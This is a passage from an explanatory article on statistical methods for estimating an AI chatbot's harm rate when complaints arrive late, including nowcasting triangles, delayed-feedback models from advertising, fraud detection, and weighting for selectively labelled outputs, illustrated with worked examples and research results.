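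McGough and colleagues tested the method on 989 weeks of dengue fever in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness in the United States. Only about 4 per cent of dengue cases were recorded in the week they began, compared with more than 80 per cent of flu cases. The method's relative root mean square error was 60 per cent for dengue and 7 per cent for flu, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the final count in 87 per cent of dengue weeks and every flu week. Complaints about AI outputs probably resemble dengue more than flu, since few people complain within days.

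An older method that modelled the delays without linking the weeks gave no estimate for the 45 per cent of dengue weeks that began with no reports. For flu, its estimates were slightly more accurate than those of McGough and colleagues, but its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the final count.

### Filling the triangle by repeated estimation

To estimate the final counts, a company needs the delay distribution, and to estimate the delay distribution it needs the final counts. An *expectation-maximisation* algorithm handles this by alternating between the two. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, start with a rough guess and repeat two steps:

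1. **Expectation.** Fill each empty cell with the number of reports that the current estimates predict.
2. **Maximisation.** Treat the table as complete, and re-estimate both the event rate and the delay distribution.

Week 4 of the invented triangle shows how the estimate converges. To keep the arithmetic short, we hold the delay distribution fixed and use the 18 complaints received so far as the first estimate of the final count. Since 55 per cent of complaints are still to come, the first round adds 0.55 × 18 = 9.9 to the 18 received and gives 27.9. The next round adds 0.55 × 27.9 to the same 18 and gives 33.3. Further rounds give 36.3, then 38.0, and approach 40, the chain-ladder answer.

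The method improves on the chain ladder by letting both the event rate and the delays depend on recorded features, which for a chatbot might be the topic, the country or the day of the week. The method assumes that every report arrives within a known maximum delay, that event counts follow a Poisson distribution, and that each event's delay is an independent draw from the delay distribution for its features. When complaints cluster, intervals based on the Poisson assumption are too narrow.

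Wilsens and colleagues compared three methods for the maximisation step on 100 simulated datasets. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, estimated the true rates and delays more accurately than a standard regression or a neural network. But all three were inaccurate on the last two days of data. Those days were the last day of one month and the first day of the next, and the models wrongly attributed part of the shortage of reports to the calendar.

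A newly released chatbot version creates the same problem. All its outputs are recent, so a nowcast that includes the version as a feature may estimate a low harm rate for it only because its complaints haven't arrived yet.

The researchers then trained the methods on 133,157 COVID-19 cases from Argentina and tested them on 171,384 later ones. XGBoost again did best, but reporting had become faster in the meantime, and the models underestimated how many reports would come early. The data contained only confirmed cases, so the researchers could test the delay estimates but not the event rate.

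A follow-up by Wilsens, Antonio and colleagues (2026), *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims*, allows for sudden surges. It stud了 267,618 claims to a Dutch insurer, more than a quarter of which came from two stormy days. Letting the claim rate follow different patterns in different kinds of weather improved the predictions, but only when the model also distinguished regions. A chatbot fault that suddenly affects one country or one product might need to be modelled in a similar way.

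### How nowcasts have performed

A fair test uses only the data the analyst had at the time, so the log needs dated rows or snapshots. Greene and colleagues re-ran the New York City health department's nowcasts for 22 March to 31 May 2020, using only the reports available on each date. They used the Bayesian smoothing method to estimate cases for each of the previous seven days, then compared the estimates with the counts as of 30 June.

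The department had used a three-week window and a Poisson distribution, which gave an average error of 544 cases a day and 95 per cent intervals that contained the true count on only 16 per cent of days. With a two-week window and a negative binomial distribution, the average error fell to 306 and coverage rose to 81 per cent. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the shorter window, and most of the improvement in coverage from the negative binomial distribution. The variance of the daily counts was typically almost 100 times what a Poisson distribution allows, partly because few people got tested at weekends. For weekdays alone, nowcasts made on Mondays with the better settings had an average error of 183 cases, against a daily average of 2,914.

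A two-week window worked because 90 per cent of the reports arrived within a week, but it would be useless for complaints that take three months. When McGough and colleagues cut the dengue window to 5 weeks, the relative error rose from 60 to 738 per cent, whereas windows of 12 weeks or more all gave similar results. A window has to be long enough to include slow reports but short enough to exclude delays that no longer apply.

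The New York test also suggests using one delay distribution for all users, even when small groups' complaints are counted separately. For 177 areas of the city, using each area's own case counts with a citywide delay distribution gave an average error of 2.9 cases a day. Estimating a separate delay distribution for each area raised the error to 3.6, presumably because most areas had too few cases to estimate one reliably.

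Data breaches are closer to AI harms, since months can pass before anyone notices them. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, fitted a negative binomial model to reports up to the end of 2022 and checked its predictions against reports from 2023. The average error was 2.3 incidents, compared with 14.4 for the plain chain ladder and 5.4 for the best of three other methods. Their cost table values every breach at $4.35 million, so dividing by that figure gives the counts. For December 2022, 155 breaches had been reported by the end of the month. The model predicted a final count of about 265, and the actual count was 272. For the whole year, it predicted 413 further reports, and 372 came.

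These results come from a single cut-off date, and they leave out every breach that took more than a year to surface. The sample size is also unclear: the article reports 859 incidents over six years, but the cost table implies nearly 1,700 for 2022 alone.

A single delay distribution may not be enough, because reporting delays can vary with the type of event. In their conflict study, which did not make nowcasts, Razakason and colleagues found that more than half of events entered the database within two weeks, and that deadlier events entered it faster. Protests appeared sooner than battles, and events in democracies sooner than those in autocracies. If serious AI harms also surface faster than minor ones, the eventual total implied by 18 complaints depends on the mix of harms. Suppose 90 per cent of complaints about injuries arrive within two weeks, but only 30 per cent of those about small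 losses do. Then 18 complaints at two weeks would imply an eventual total of 20 if all were about injuries, or 60 if all were about small losses. A company with enough data should therefore make a separate triangle for each type of harm.

### A new form speeds up complaints

Suppose the company adds a complaint button to the chat window, and 60 per cent of complaints now arrive within two weeks, up from 45 per cent. The outputs are no worse, and the final count will still be 40. After two weeks the company has 24 complaints. It divides by the old 0.45 and gets a nowcast of 53, which wrongly shows a rise of a third.

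Tariq and colleagues estimate changing delays from only the most recent reporting periods. This helps only after enough new reports have arrived. A company that knows about a change in advance can instead adjust the delays in its older records. During the mpox outbreak, a new laboratory procedure added a day of processing from 30 June 2022, and later changes slowed weekend samples. Overton and colleagues lengthened the delays in the older records to match. This adjustment raised coverage of the 95 per cent intervals over the summer from 91 to 94 per cent, with most of the improvement in early July, just after the new procedure began.

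The complaint button is harder to correct for because it may lead more people to complain as well as making them complain sooner. Either effect would raise the early count. To tell them apart, the company could give the button to a random half of its users and follow both halves for the full waiting period. If the final counts match, the button has only made people complain sooner.

### A news story releases a backlog

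Now suppose a newspaper reports in week 5 on the chatbot's errors, and 20 more people complain about answers from week 1. The final cell for week 1 becomes 60 instead of 40, and the last growth factor rises from 40/36 to 60/36. Every later row uses this factor, so the estimate for week 4 rises from 40 to 60 even though no new complaint about week 4 has arrived. The estimate for week 5 also rises to 60.

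Such backlogs occur in practice. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were each more than 40 weeks old, all from one source. Razakason and colleagues removed the two largest such batches before estimating delays. A company could likewise leave complaints that follow a news story out of its delay estimates, but it should still count them in the totals for the weeks when the outputs were produced, because the harms may be real. Whether recent weeks will also reach 60 depends on whether the story prompts users from those weeks to complain too. The company can publish estimates made with and without the backlog.

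Publicity can also prompt people with recent problems to complain at once. The dengue data show similar jumps in August 1998 and August 2010, when first-week reports rose by 16 and 17 after ten weeks of much smaller changes. Bayesian smoothing greatly overestimated the final count both times and corrected the error a week later.

### A harm takes longer than the records go back

The invented triangle ends after five weeks, so the chain ladder treats the count at that age as final. If a fifth of all complaints took longer, only 36 per cent would have arrived within two weeks, and a count of 18 at that point would imply an eventual total of 50. No one could detect these later complaints from the triangle alone. Moffatt's complaint to Air Canada came after 86 days, so a five-week triangle would have left it out.

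Actuaries allow for such cases with a *tail factor*, an extra multiplier for reports that arrive after the last column. Here it would be 50/40 = 1.25. The company cannot calculate this factor from its own records, so it has to take it from an older product, another industry or judgement. Tails can be long. In the conflict data, about 84 per cent of events had appeared after 20 weeks, but roughly a tenth were still missing after 100 weeks, largely because of bulk uploads. Without a credible tail factor, the company should describe its estimate as the number of complaints expected within five weeks.

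### The corrected count is still a count of reports

Even a perfect nowcast would count only the harms that people eventually report. Harms that nobody reports never appear in the triangle, so the nowcast does not help estimate the reporting probability. Some of the 40 complaints may also prove unfounded, and the company has to subtract those to get a count of reported harms.

A change in the reporting probability can therefore look like a change in safety. At the start of the mpox outbreak, health teams recorded the date of first symptoms for more than 90 per cent of cases. By mid-July 2022 this had fallen to about 50 per cent because the questionnaires had become optional. Overton and colleagues did not correct for this drop, and they warn that it distorted the peak of their curve. Similarly, if customers came to believe that complaining to an airline was pointless, complaints would fall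 by the same proportion at every delay, and a nowcast would make the airline's chatbot look safer than it was.

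## Training a harm predictor before its labels are complete

A nowcast estimates how many complaints about last week's outputs are still to come, but not which outputs they will concern. A company that wants staff to check risky answers, or wants to warn customers early, needs a predictor that estimates each new output's probability of later harm. It can train one on past outputs, using features such as the topic, the length of the conversation and the model version. But the newest outputs, which most resemble future ones, have the least complete labels.

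Advertising companies have worked on the same problem for more than a decade. Many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a purchase or another agreed action, called a *conversion*, so the company placing the adverts has to predict which clicks will convert. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) reports that the delay between click and conversion ranges from a few milliseconds to months. Most of the experiments below use click logs published by Criteo, an advertising company. About 23 per cent of the clicks in these logs converted, which is far higher than the rate of harm anyone would expect from AI outputs.

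### Waiting or training at once

The cautious policy is to wait until cases close and train only on final labels. With a 90-day wait, the predictor learns nothing from the outputs of a model released last month. Advertisers have the same problem with new campaigns. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, cite a dataset in which new campaigns accounted for 11.3 per cent of traffic. In the Criteo logs, half of the conversions came more than a day after the click and 13 per cent more than two weeks after it. Waiting reduces accuracy more when the data change quickly. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that even a five-minute delay in updating the predictor at Twitter could badly damage its performance.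 Questions to an airline's chatbot probably change more slowly than adverts, except when the company replaces the underlying model.

The other simple policy is to train at once and count every output without a complaint as harmless. This fills the training data with premature negatives. Yasui and colleagues show that the resulting error always has the same direction:

chance of a label by today = chance of an eventual label × chance that it has already arrived

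The last factor is at most 1, so the predictor's probabilities are too low. The underestimate is largest for new model versions and slow harms, because few of their labels have had time to arrive.

Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, measured how much premature negatives harm a predictor. They trained a predictor on older Criteo clicks, then updated it every hour and tested it on the following hour. Their main measure of its probabilities was *log loss*, which rises when a predictor gives a low probability to something that then happens. Without the hourly updates, the predictor had a log loss of 0.543. With updates that labelled each click after only 15 minutes and never corrected the label, the log loss was 0.615. Only 35 per cent of Criteo conversions arrive within 15 minutes, so most were wrongly labelled as negatives, and the harm from those labels outweighed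 the benefit of fresh data.

On data from the shopping site Taobao, where 55 per cent of conversions arrive that quickly, the two log losses were almost equal. The updated predictor ranked clicks better, placing a converting click above a non-converting one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the old predictor. Premature negatives can lower all the probabilities while leaving their order largely intact. A company might still use such a predictor to send the riskiest answers to its reviewers, but it could not add up the probabilities to get a harm rate.

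### A likelihood that depends on age

An hour without a complaint means little, and three months without one mean a lot. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, turned this idea into a training method that estimates two things together: the probability p that a case will ever get a positive label, and the distribution of the delay before it does. Both can depend on the features of the case. Training looks for the values that make the observed record most probable. In terms of AI outputs, each case contributes one factor to that probability:

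- **An output labelled harmful after d days** contributes p × f(d), where f(d) is the probability density of a delay of d days.
- **An output of age e with no label** has two possible explanations. Either no label will ever come, which has probability 1 − p, or a label is coming but takes longer than e, which has probability p × S(e). Here S(e) is the chance that the delay exceeds e. The record looks the same in both cases, so the output contributes the sum, 1 − p + p × S(e).

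Chapelle assumed that delays follow an *exponential distribution*, for which S(e) = exp(−e/m) and f(d) = exp(−d/m)/m, where m is the mean delay.

A new output has S(0) = 1, so it contributes 1 − p + p = 1 whatever the value of p, and has no effect on training. As it ages with no report of harm, S(e) falls towards 0 and its contribution approaches 1 − p, the same as for a confirmed negative. The method therefore treats the lack of a report as stronger evidence that the output was harmless as more time passes.

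Take an output with p = 0.02 and a mean delay of 14 days that has drawn no complaint for 7 days. The chance that a delay exceeds 7 days is exp(−7/14) = 0.607. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a harm label is still coming is:

p × S(7) / (1 − p + p × S(7)) = 0.0121 / 0.9921 = 1.2 per cent

After a week without a report of harm, the risk has fallen only from 2 to 1.2 per cent. It would be about 0.3 per cent after 28 days and about 0.003 per cent after 90 days. Counting the output as harmless after one week would ignore more than half of the original risk.

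For a group of similar outputs of the same age, maximizing the likelihood gives the same estimate as a nowcast. Suppose 10,000 such outputs are 7 days old and have drawn 79 complaints. By then 39.3 per cent of complaints should have arrived, so the likelihood is highest at p = 79 / (10,000 × 0.393) = 2 per cent. The advantage of Chapelle's method is that it can combine outputs of different ages and kinds, and then score a new one.

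Yasui and colleagues later tested Chapelle's method on seven overlapping three-week stretches of the Criteo logs, each followed by a test day whose clicks they tracked for 30 days. The method's average log loss was 0.399, compared with 0.408 for a standard regression that ignored the delay.

### Delays that do not fit the formula

An exponential distribution assumes that an outstanding report is equally likely to arrive the next day, however old the case is. Real delays often don't fit this assumption. In a Criteo dataset from 2020, 58.7 per cent of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). An exponential curve with the same first day would leave only 0.2 per cent of conversions after the first week. If the later conversions were spread evenly over the rest of a 30-day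 period, about a third of all conversions would come after the first week. If harm reports followed the same pattern, a predictor using the exponential curve would treat unreported cases as harmless much too early.

Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google found in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) that delays also differ between advertisers and change over time. One click can lead to several conversions, just as one piece of bad advice can cause several losses.

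*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) replaced the exponential formula with a curve whose shape comes from the data. It models the *hazard*, which is the rate at which labels arrive at a given age among cases whose labels are still on the way. The hazard is the sum of 10 to 30 bell-shaped bumps, evenly spaced along the time axis, whose heights depend on the case's features. S(e) is then exp(−area under the hazard up to age e). Such a curve could represent complaints that bunch together when monthly bills arrive.

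Their training method is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, like the one that fills in a reporting triangle. It first calculates the probability that each silent case will still convert (1.2 per cent in the example above). It then refits the predictor and the delay curve using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

| Log loss on Criteo clicks | All campaigns | Recent campaigns |
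|---|---|---|
| Delay ignored | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| Exponential delays | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Flexible delays | 0.344 | 0.258 |

For recent campaigns, using the wrong delay formula was worse than ignoring the delay. However, Yoshikawa and Imai counted a test click as negative if it had not converted by the end of a test period of about a day. Their test therefore measured how well predictors identified quick conversions, and it is weak evidence of how well they identify eventual ones.

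### Entering a case twice

Chapelle's method needs the current age of every silent case each time it trains, and it can be slow. Yasui and colleagues spent about 140 hours training Chapelle's method on the seven stretches of Criteo data, compared with 2.1 hours for their own. Ktena and colleagues wanted a method that could run continuously. Their system immediately adds every case to the training data as a negative. If a positive label arrives later, the system adds the case again as a positive and keeps the first entry.

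The training data then contain too many negatives, but by a known amount. Suppose 1,000 similar outputs each have a 2 per cent chance of drawing a complaint. They produce 1,000 negative entries and, in time, 20 positive ones. The share of positives among all entries, b, is:

b = p / (1 + p) = 20 / 1,020 = 0.0196

Multiplying both sides by 1 + p gives b + bp = p, and solving for p gives:

p = b / (1 − b) = 20 / 1,000 = 0.02

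One option is to train an ordinary predictor, which learns b, and convert its outputs with this formula. Ktena and colleagues call this calibration. The other is to reweight the entries during training. Each positive entry gets a weight of 1 + p and each negative a weight of (1 + p) × (1 − p), using the predictor's current estimate for p. In the example, the positives then have a total weight of 20.4 and the negatives 999.6, so positives make up 2 per cent of the combined weight.

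For rare harms, either correction changes little, since b is 1.96 per cent when p is 2 per cent. An AI company would therefore get nearly all the benefit from the second entry alone. The corrections matter more at Criteo's conversion rate of 23 per cent, where b would be about 19 per cent.

Ktena and colleagues trained predictors on 668 million records of video adverts on Twitter and tested them on 7 million from the following day. They measured how far each method reduced the log loss compared with always predicting the average click rate. The reduction was 7.8 per cent without a correction, 12.1 per cent with Chapelle's likelihood, 13.5 per cent with reweighting and 13.6 per cent with calibration. In a week-long live test, reweighting and calibration each raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55 per cent over uncorrected training. The label delays were short, as the researchers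 treated a label as final after only nine hours. On the Criteo data, where delays are longer, calibration and Chapelle's likelihood were barely better than no correction.

Gu and colleagues noticed that the second entry makes the data over-represent the kinds of case that tend to convert, because cases that convert appear twice and others only once. Their method, DEFER, waits briefly before entering each case. Once the period for conversions has ended, it enters the negatives a second time too. It also reweights the entries. The table shows their results, where lower numbers are better.

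| Training method | Log loss, Criteo | Log loss, Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Older data only | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| 15-minute wait, no second entry | 0.615 | 0.775 |
| Second entry for conversions, no correction | 0.430 | 0.744 |
| Second entry for conversions, calibration | 0.466 | 0.720 |
| Second entry for conversions, reweighting | 0.401 | 0.659 |
| DEFER | 0.394 | 0.655 |
| True labels from the start | 0.389 | 0.644 |

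Calibration made the Criteo result worse, possibly because the formula magnifies errors at high probabilities. When b rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the formula's output rises from 0.67 to 1. Probabilities of AI harm would rarely be high enough for this to matter. In live tests at Alibaba, DEFER raised the conversion rate by 8.5 per cent compared with a predictor that did not keep learning.

Calibration and reweighting both assume that every positive entry has arrived, so they underestimate the harm rate of a new model version, whose outputs enter as negatives at once but whose complaints follow weeks later. If 10,000 of its outputs are 7 days old and have drawn 79 complaints, b / (1 − b) gives 0.79 per cent, although the eventual rate is 2 per cent. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the negative entries affect the predictor before the positive ones do, and propose time-dependent weights as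 future work.

### Filling in the missing labels

A silent case can also count partly as a positive and partly as a negative. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, train a second predictor to estimate w, the chance that a case without a label will later get a positive label. The main predictor then counts the case as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w. The value w is a *stand-in label*, a predicted probability used in place of a missing label.

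If w is accurate, the filled-in labels have the right average. Of the 10,000 outputs in the example, 79 have drawn complaints and the other 9,921 each have a w of 1.22 per cent. The labels add up to 79 + 121 = 200 positives, or 2 per cent of the outputs.

The second predictor needs training data of its own, and Wang and colleagues create them with an imagined deadline, a technique they take from Yasui and colleagues. On 30 June, for example, a company would pretend that it was still 23 June:

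1. It selects the outputs that had drawn no complaint by 23 June.
2. It marks those that drew one between 23 and 30 June as positive and the others as negative.
3. It trains the second predictor on these marks, using each output's features and its age on 23 June.
4. It applies the second predictor to the outputs that are still silent on 30 June, using their current ages.

This procedure does not assume a particular distribution of delays, but it requires a log of when each complaint arrived. It still produces some premature negatives, because some complaints arrive after 30 June. A longer gap between the two dates produces fewer premature negatives but makes the training data older. On the Criteo logs, the best gap was about a week. With a mean delay of 14 days, a company would need a gap of 42 days to catch 95 per cent of the outstanding complaints.

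Wang and colleagues tested the method with four types of neural network on 6.4 million Criteo clicks. A network that ignored the delay had a higher log loss than one trained on the true labels, and they measured how much of this gap each method closed. Their method closed 80 to 84 per cent, depending on the network. The importance weights of Yasui and colleagues, which count observed positives more heavily and doubtful negatives less, closed 60 to 68 per cent, and Chapelle's likelihood closed 26 to 37 per cent. The method also beat the two strongest alternatives on data from game adverts with a conversion rate of 0.5 per cent, which is closer to the rate of a rare harm. It was least accurate for the slowest labels. The second predictor ranked a silent case that later converted above one that never did 87 per cent of the time for the shortest delays and 78 per cent for the longest.

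### Two sources of labels in fraud detection

Card fraud resembles AI harm more closely than advertising does, because banks learn about it in two ways. Investigators check the few payments that a predictor scores as most suspicious and reach a verdict within days. The bank relies on customers to report fraud among the other payments, which can take weeks, and it treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it in time. Similarly, an AI company's staff may review flagged conversations while its customers complain about some of the others.

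If the bank pools recent investigator verdicts with labels from older payments whose dispute period has ended, the older payments outnumber the verdicts so heavily that the predictor mostly learns old fraud patterns. The bank can instead train a separate predictor on each set and average their probabilities. The predictor trained on verdicts can learn a new type of fraud quickly, while the one trained on older payments covers the ordinary payments that investigators never see.

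The average may rank cases well but still be badly wrong as a probability. In the invented example of 1,000 chatbot conversations, 80 of the 200 flagged conversations caused harm, and so did 20 of the other 800. A predictor trained only on verdicts about flagged conversations would learn a harm rate of 40 per cent. If its features could not distinguish the two groups, it would also predict 40 per cent for unflagged conversations, whose true rate is 2.5 per cent. Averaging that with a correct second prediction still gives about 21 per cent. Adding randomly reviewed unflagged conversations to the training data, weighted as in that example, would prevent this.

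### Learning from outputs that have no label

*Semi-supervised* methods also try to learn from the unlabelled cases. In self-training, a predictor labels the cases where its confidence is highest and then trains on those labels. Clustering methods group similar cases and spread a label through the group, so a complaint about one answer on infant fares would raise the estimated risk of similar answers. These methods work only if similar cases tend to have the same label.

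In their survey, Gomes and colleagues describe an extreme setting in which labels exist only at the start of a stream. Two methods for this setting, APT and COMPOSE, track later changes in the data without new labels. Gomes and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently check whether the predictor is still accurate without such labels.

These methods work poorly with complaints. When harm is rare, a predictor's most confident predictions are for outputs it scores as harmless. Self-training would then label outputs that have drawn no complaint as harmless and train the predictor on those labels, which repeats the mistake of counting outputs as harmless before complaints have had time to arrive. Similarity between outputs can also mislead, because a right and a wrong answer about a refund deadline may differ by a single number. Unlabelled conversations can still show that customers have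 started asking about a subject missing from the predictor's training data.

### Oversampling rare harms

When only a few outputs in a thousand have a harm label, a predictor can achieve high accuracy by labeling every output harmless. *Oversampling* counters this by repeating the rare cases during training or by creating artificial ones, usually by blending similar real cases. When labels arrive late, the artificial cases may imitate a kind of harm that has since disappeared.

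Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested nine oversampling methods and six plain learners on six artificial and six real streams. On the real streams, labels arrived after a delay of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 per cent of the stream's length. They also let each learner rescore the cases still waiting for labels as it learned from newly arrived ones. Rescoring can improve an estimate of how many recent answers did harm, though it cannot stop a harmful answer from reaching a customer. They measured success by multiplying the share of rare cases recognised by the share of common cases recognised and taking the square root, so a perfect learner scores 1.

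Rescoring helped every oversampling method on the artificial streams, but on the real ones it helped mainly where the delay had lowered scores. On forest-cover data, several methods lost more than half of their score as the delay grew to 1 per cent, and rescoring recovered up to 0.25 points. On 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17 per cent were fraudulent, the delay hardly affected scores and rescoring had no consistent effect.

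Awad and Sengar then compared how much rescoring improved each oversampling method and its plain counterpart. On the real streams, oversampling significantly increased the gain in only one of the nine pairs, which used naive Bayes, a simple learner that does not adapt to drift by itself. In overall score, the best oversampling method beat the best plain learner on four of the six real streams, by 0.004 to 0.032 points. On the fraud data, the best oversampling method scored 0.902 and the best plain learner 0.897. To achieve these gains, the oversampling methods replayed extra cases totaling between a quarter of the stream's length and almost 16 times its length.

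The study assigns every case a label after a fixed delay, so it does not cover harms that nobody reports. Its score also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, and oversampling distorts them. If 2 per cent of outputs are harmful and the company counts each harmful one 49 times, a predictor will learn an average risk of 50 per cent. The company would have to divide the predicted odds by 49 before using them to estimate a harm rate.

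### Purchases get logged, but many harms do not

In advertising, the log eventually records every purchase, so a click with no recorded purchase after a long enough wait is a true negative. Researchers can also wait a month and test their predictors against nearly complete labels. Neither method works for complaints, because a harmed customer may never complain.

To see how this affects Chapelle's likelihood, let h be the chance that an output does harm and r the reporting probability. An output that draws a complaint after d days now contributes h × r × f(d). An output of age e without a complaint has three possible explanations: it did no harm, it did harm that nobody will report, or a report is still on the way. Adding up their probabilities gives:

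(1 − h) + h × (1 − r) + h × r × S(e) = 1 − hr + hr × S(e)

This is the original formula with hr in place of p. Because h and r appear only as a product, the method estimates the chance of a *reported* harm. An estimate of 2 per cent could mean a true harm rate of 2 per cent with every harm reported, or 40 per cent with one in twenty reported, and more complaints data would not distinguish these cases.

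As in a nowcast, the company can't tell from its records how many complaints will arrive after a delay longer than those records cover. A flexible delay curve fits equally well whether or not more complaints will come after the last recorded age. Fitting an exponential curve would give an answer, but only because its formula determines what happens after the records end.

The streaming methods and label correction learn from the same complaints, so they have the same limit. DEFER, for example, would enter an unreported harm a second time as a negative, which would train the predictor to treat it as harmless.

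The scores can also rank outputs wrongly if some harms are easier to report than others. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers about refunds do harm and 50 per cent of the harmed customers complain, while 4 per cent of its answers about medicines do harm and only 5 per cent of the harmed customers complain. A perfectly trained predictor would give the refund answers a risk of 1 per cent and the medical answers a risk of 0.2 per cent. If the company used these scores to choose conversations for staff to read, the staff would spend most of their time on refunds, although the medical answers do harm twice as often.

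## Estimating the current rate from late and selective labels

A company that wants this month's harm rate usually has labels for only some of its outputs. It can ignore the unlabelled outputs, count some labelled outputs more than once to make up for them, or use a predicted probability of harm for each unlabelled output. These choices can give very different rates, even when every label is correct.

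### Three estimates from one table

This example again uses 1,000 invented chatbot conversations with one answer each. A filter flags 200 answers, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. This time the company holds back the flagged answers, so "harmful" means that an answer did harm or would have done so if sent. Staff later label all 800 answers that customers received, but only a random tenth of those held back. Lenders have a similar gap in their data, since they never learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid.

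| Group | Outputs | Harmful (unknown to the company) | Chance of a label | Labelled | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 20 | 1 | 800 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | 820 | 28 |

The same labels give three estimates of the true rate of 10 per cent:

- **Labelled outputs only.** 28 / 820 = 3.4 per cent.
- **Inverse-probability weighting.** Each labelled output counts as 1 divided by its chance of getting a label, so each labelled flagged output counts as ten. The estimate is (8 × 10 + 20) / 1,000 = 10 per cent.
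- **Stand-in labels.** If a predictor correctly gives each of the 180 unlabelled outputs a 40 per cent chance of harm, they add 72 harms to the 28 known ones. The estimate is 100 / 1,000 = 10 per cent.

Weighting works because an output with a one-in-ten chance of being labeled counts ten times if it is labeled and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The company has to know each output's chance of being labeled, and none of those chances can be zero.

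Weighting makes the estimate less precise. One more harmful answer among the 20 audited ones would raise it from 10 to 11 per cent. The *effective sample size*, which measures this loss of precision, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 1,000² / 2,800 = 357. The 820 labels therefore give about as much precision as 357 equally weighted labels.

Stand-ins are more precise than weights only if the predictor can use other information, such as a pattern that also holds among unflagged answers. If the company takes its 40 per cent from the 20 audited answers, the stand-ins give the same estimate as the weights, with the same uncertainty.

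Pinterest uses weighting every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system samples items in proportion to their views and a risk score, then has a language model label them. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation with worse scores, the bias stayed below 0.3 per cent of the rate, while the 95 per cent interval grew by 27 to 63 per cent. Relying too heavily on the score also reduced precision. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items had very large weights.

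Weighting cannot correct wrong labels. If 0.1 per cent of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, about half of the flagged items do not break the rule.

### How recall relates to the harm rate

Prati and de Faria tested all three estimates, but they measured errors in the predictor's *recall*, the share of harmful cases that it flags. Recall and the harm rate come from the same table:

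| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 780 | 900 |

Recall is 80 / 100 = 0.80. The harm rate is the top-row total divided by all outputs, or 100 / 1,000. With labelled outputs only, the top row has 8 flagged and 20 unflagged answers, so recall appears to be 8 / 28 = 0.29, a bias of −0.51.

A small error in recall can accompany a much larger error in the harm rate. If the stand-ins for the 180 unlabelled answers were 50 per cent instead of 40, the table would have 98 harmful flagged answers and 118 harmful answers in all. Recall would be 0.83, only 0.03 too high, but the harm rate would be 11.8 per cent, almost a fifth too high. The extra harmful answers increase both the top and the bottom of the recall fraction, so their effects partly cancel.

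### Replacing stand-ins as labels arrive

In a stream, some of the missing labels arrive later. Grzenda and colleagues proposed *continuous re-evaluation* in 2020 to evaluate predictors in this situation. While a case waits for its label, the predictor keeps learning from other cases and makes new predictions for the waiting one. When the label arrives, the evaluator scores all the predictions for that case, from first to last. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a new app that a predictor reassesses until someone establishes whether it is malware.

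Continuous re-evaluation shows how quickly a predictor corrects itself, but it does not estimate the current harm rate, because a case counts only once its label has arrived. The method also assumes every label eventually arrives. Gomes and colleagues suggest adapting it to partly labelled streams by using only the cases that get labels, but this would reintroduce selection bias.

Prati and de Faria include every case from the start and correct it later:

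1. **Predict.** When an output arrives, the predictor gives it a score. A calibration step, fitted to outputs whose labels have already arrived, turns the score into a probability of harm.
2. **Add.** All counts in the table shrink slightly, for example by 1 per cent, so that old outputs gradually lose influence. The new output then enters as a fraction. If it is flagged and has a stand-in of 0.4, it adds 0.4 of a case to "harmful, flagged" and 0.6 to "harmless, flagged", both multiplied by 0.01.
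3. **Replace.** If the label arrives, the update removes the stand-in and adds the label, using the weight that the output has by then.
4. **Stop waiting.** Once an output's weight is negligible, the update no longer waits for its label. The stand-in stays in the table and continues to fade.

With α as the share of each count that remains after one step, here 0.99, a new label changes the estimated harm rate by:

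change = (1 − α) × α^(outputs since then) × (label − stand-in)

If someone confirms a harm 25 outputs later, and the stand-in was 0.4, the estimate rises by 0.01 × 0.78 × 0.6, or 0.47 percentage points. If the output proves harmless, the estimate falls by 0.31 points. The update has to subtract the stand-in it originally added, because subtracting a recalculated one would leave part of the old value in the table.

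A company that relies on complaints has to keep every output, because any of them might still draw a complaint, while a company that chooses which outputs to review needs to keep only those awaiting review. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, keeping every output raised the average number of waiting cases from 19 to 115.

### Why the bias follows calibration error

Labelled outputs contribute the same amount to the true rate and to the estimated one, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Only unlabelled outputs remain. If all N outputs have equal weight:

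true rate − estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of (label − stand-in) over the unlabelled outputs

Dividing and multiplying by the number of unlabelled outputs gives:

true rate − estimated rate = share unlabelled × (their actual harm frequency − their average stand-in)

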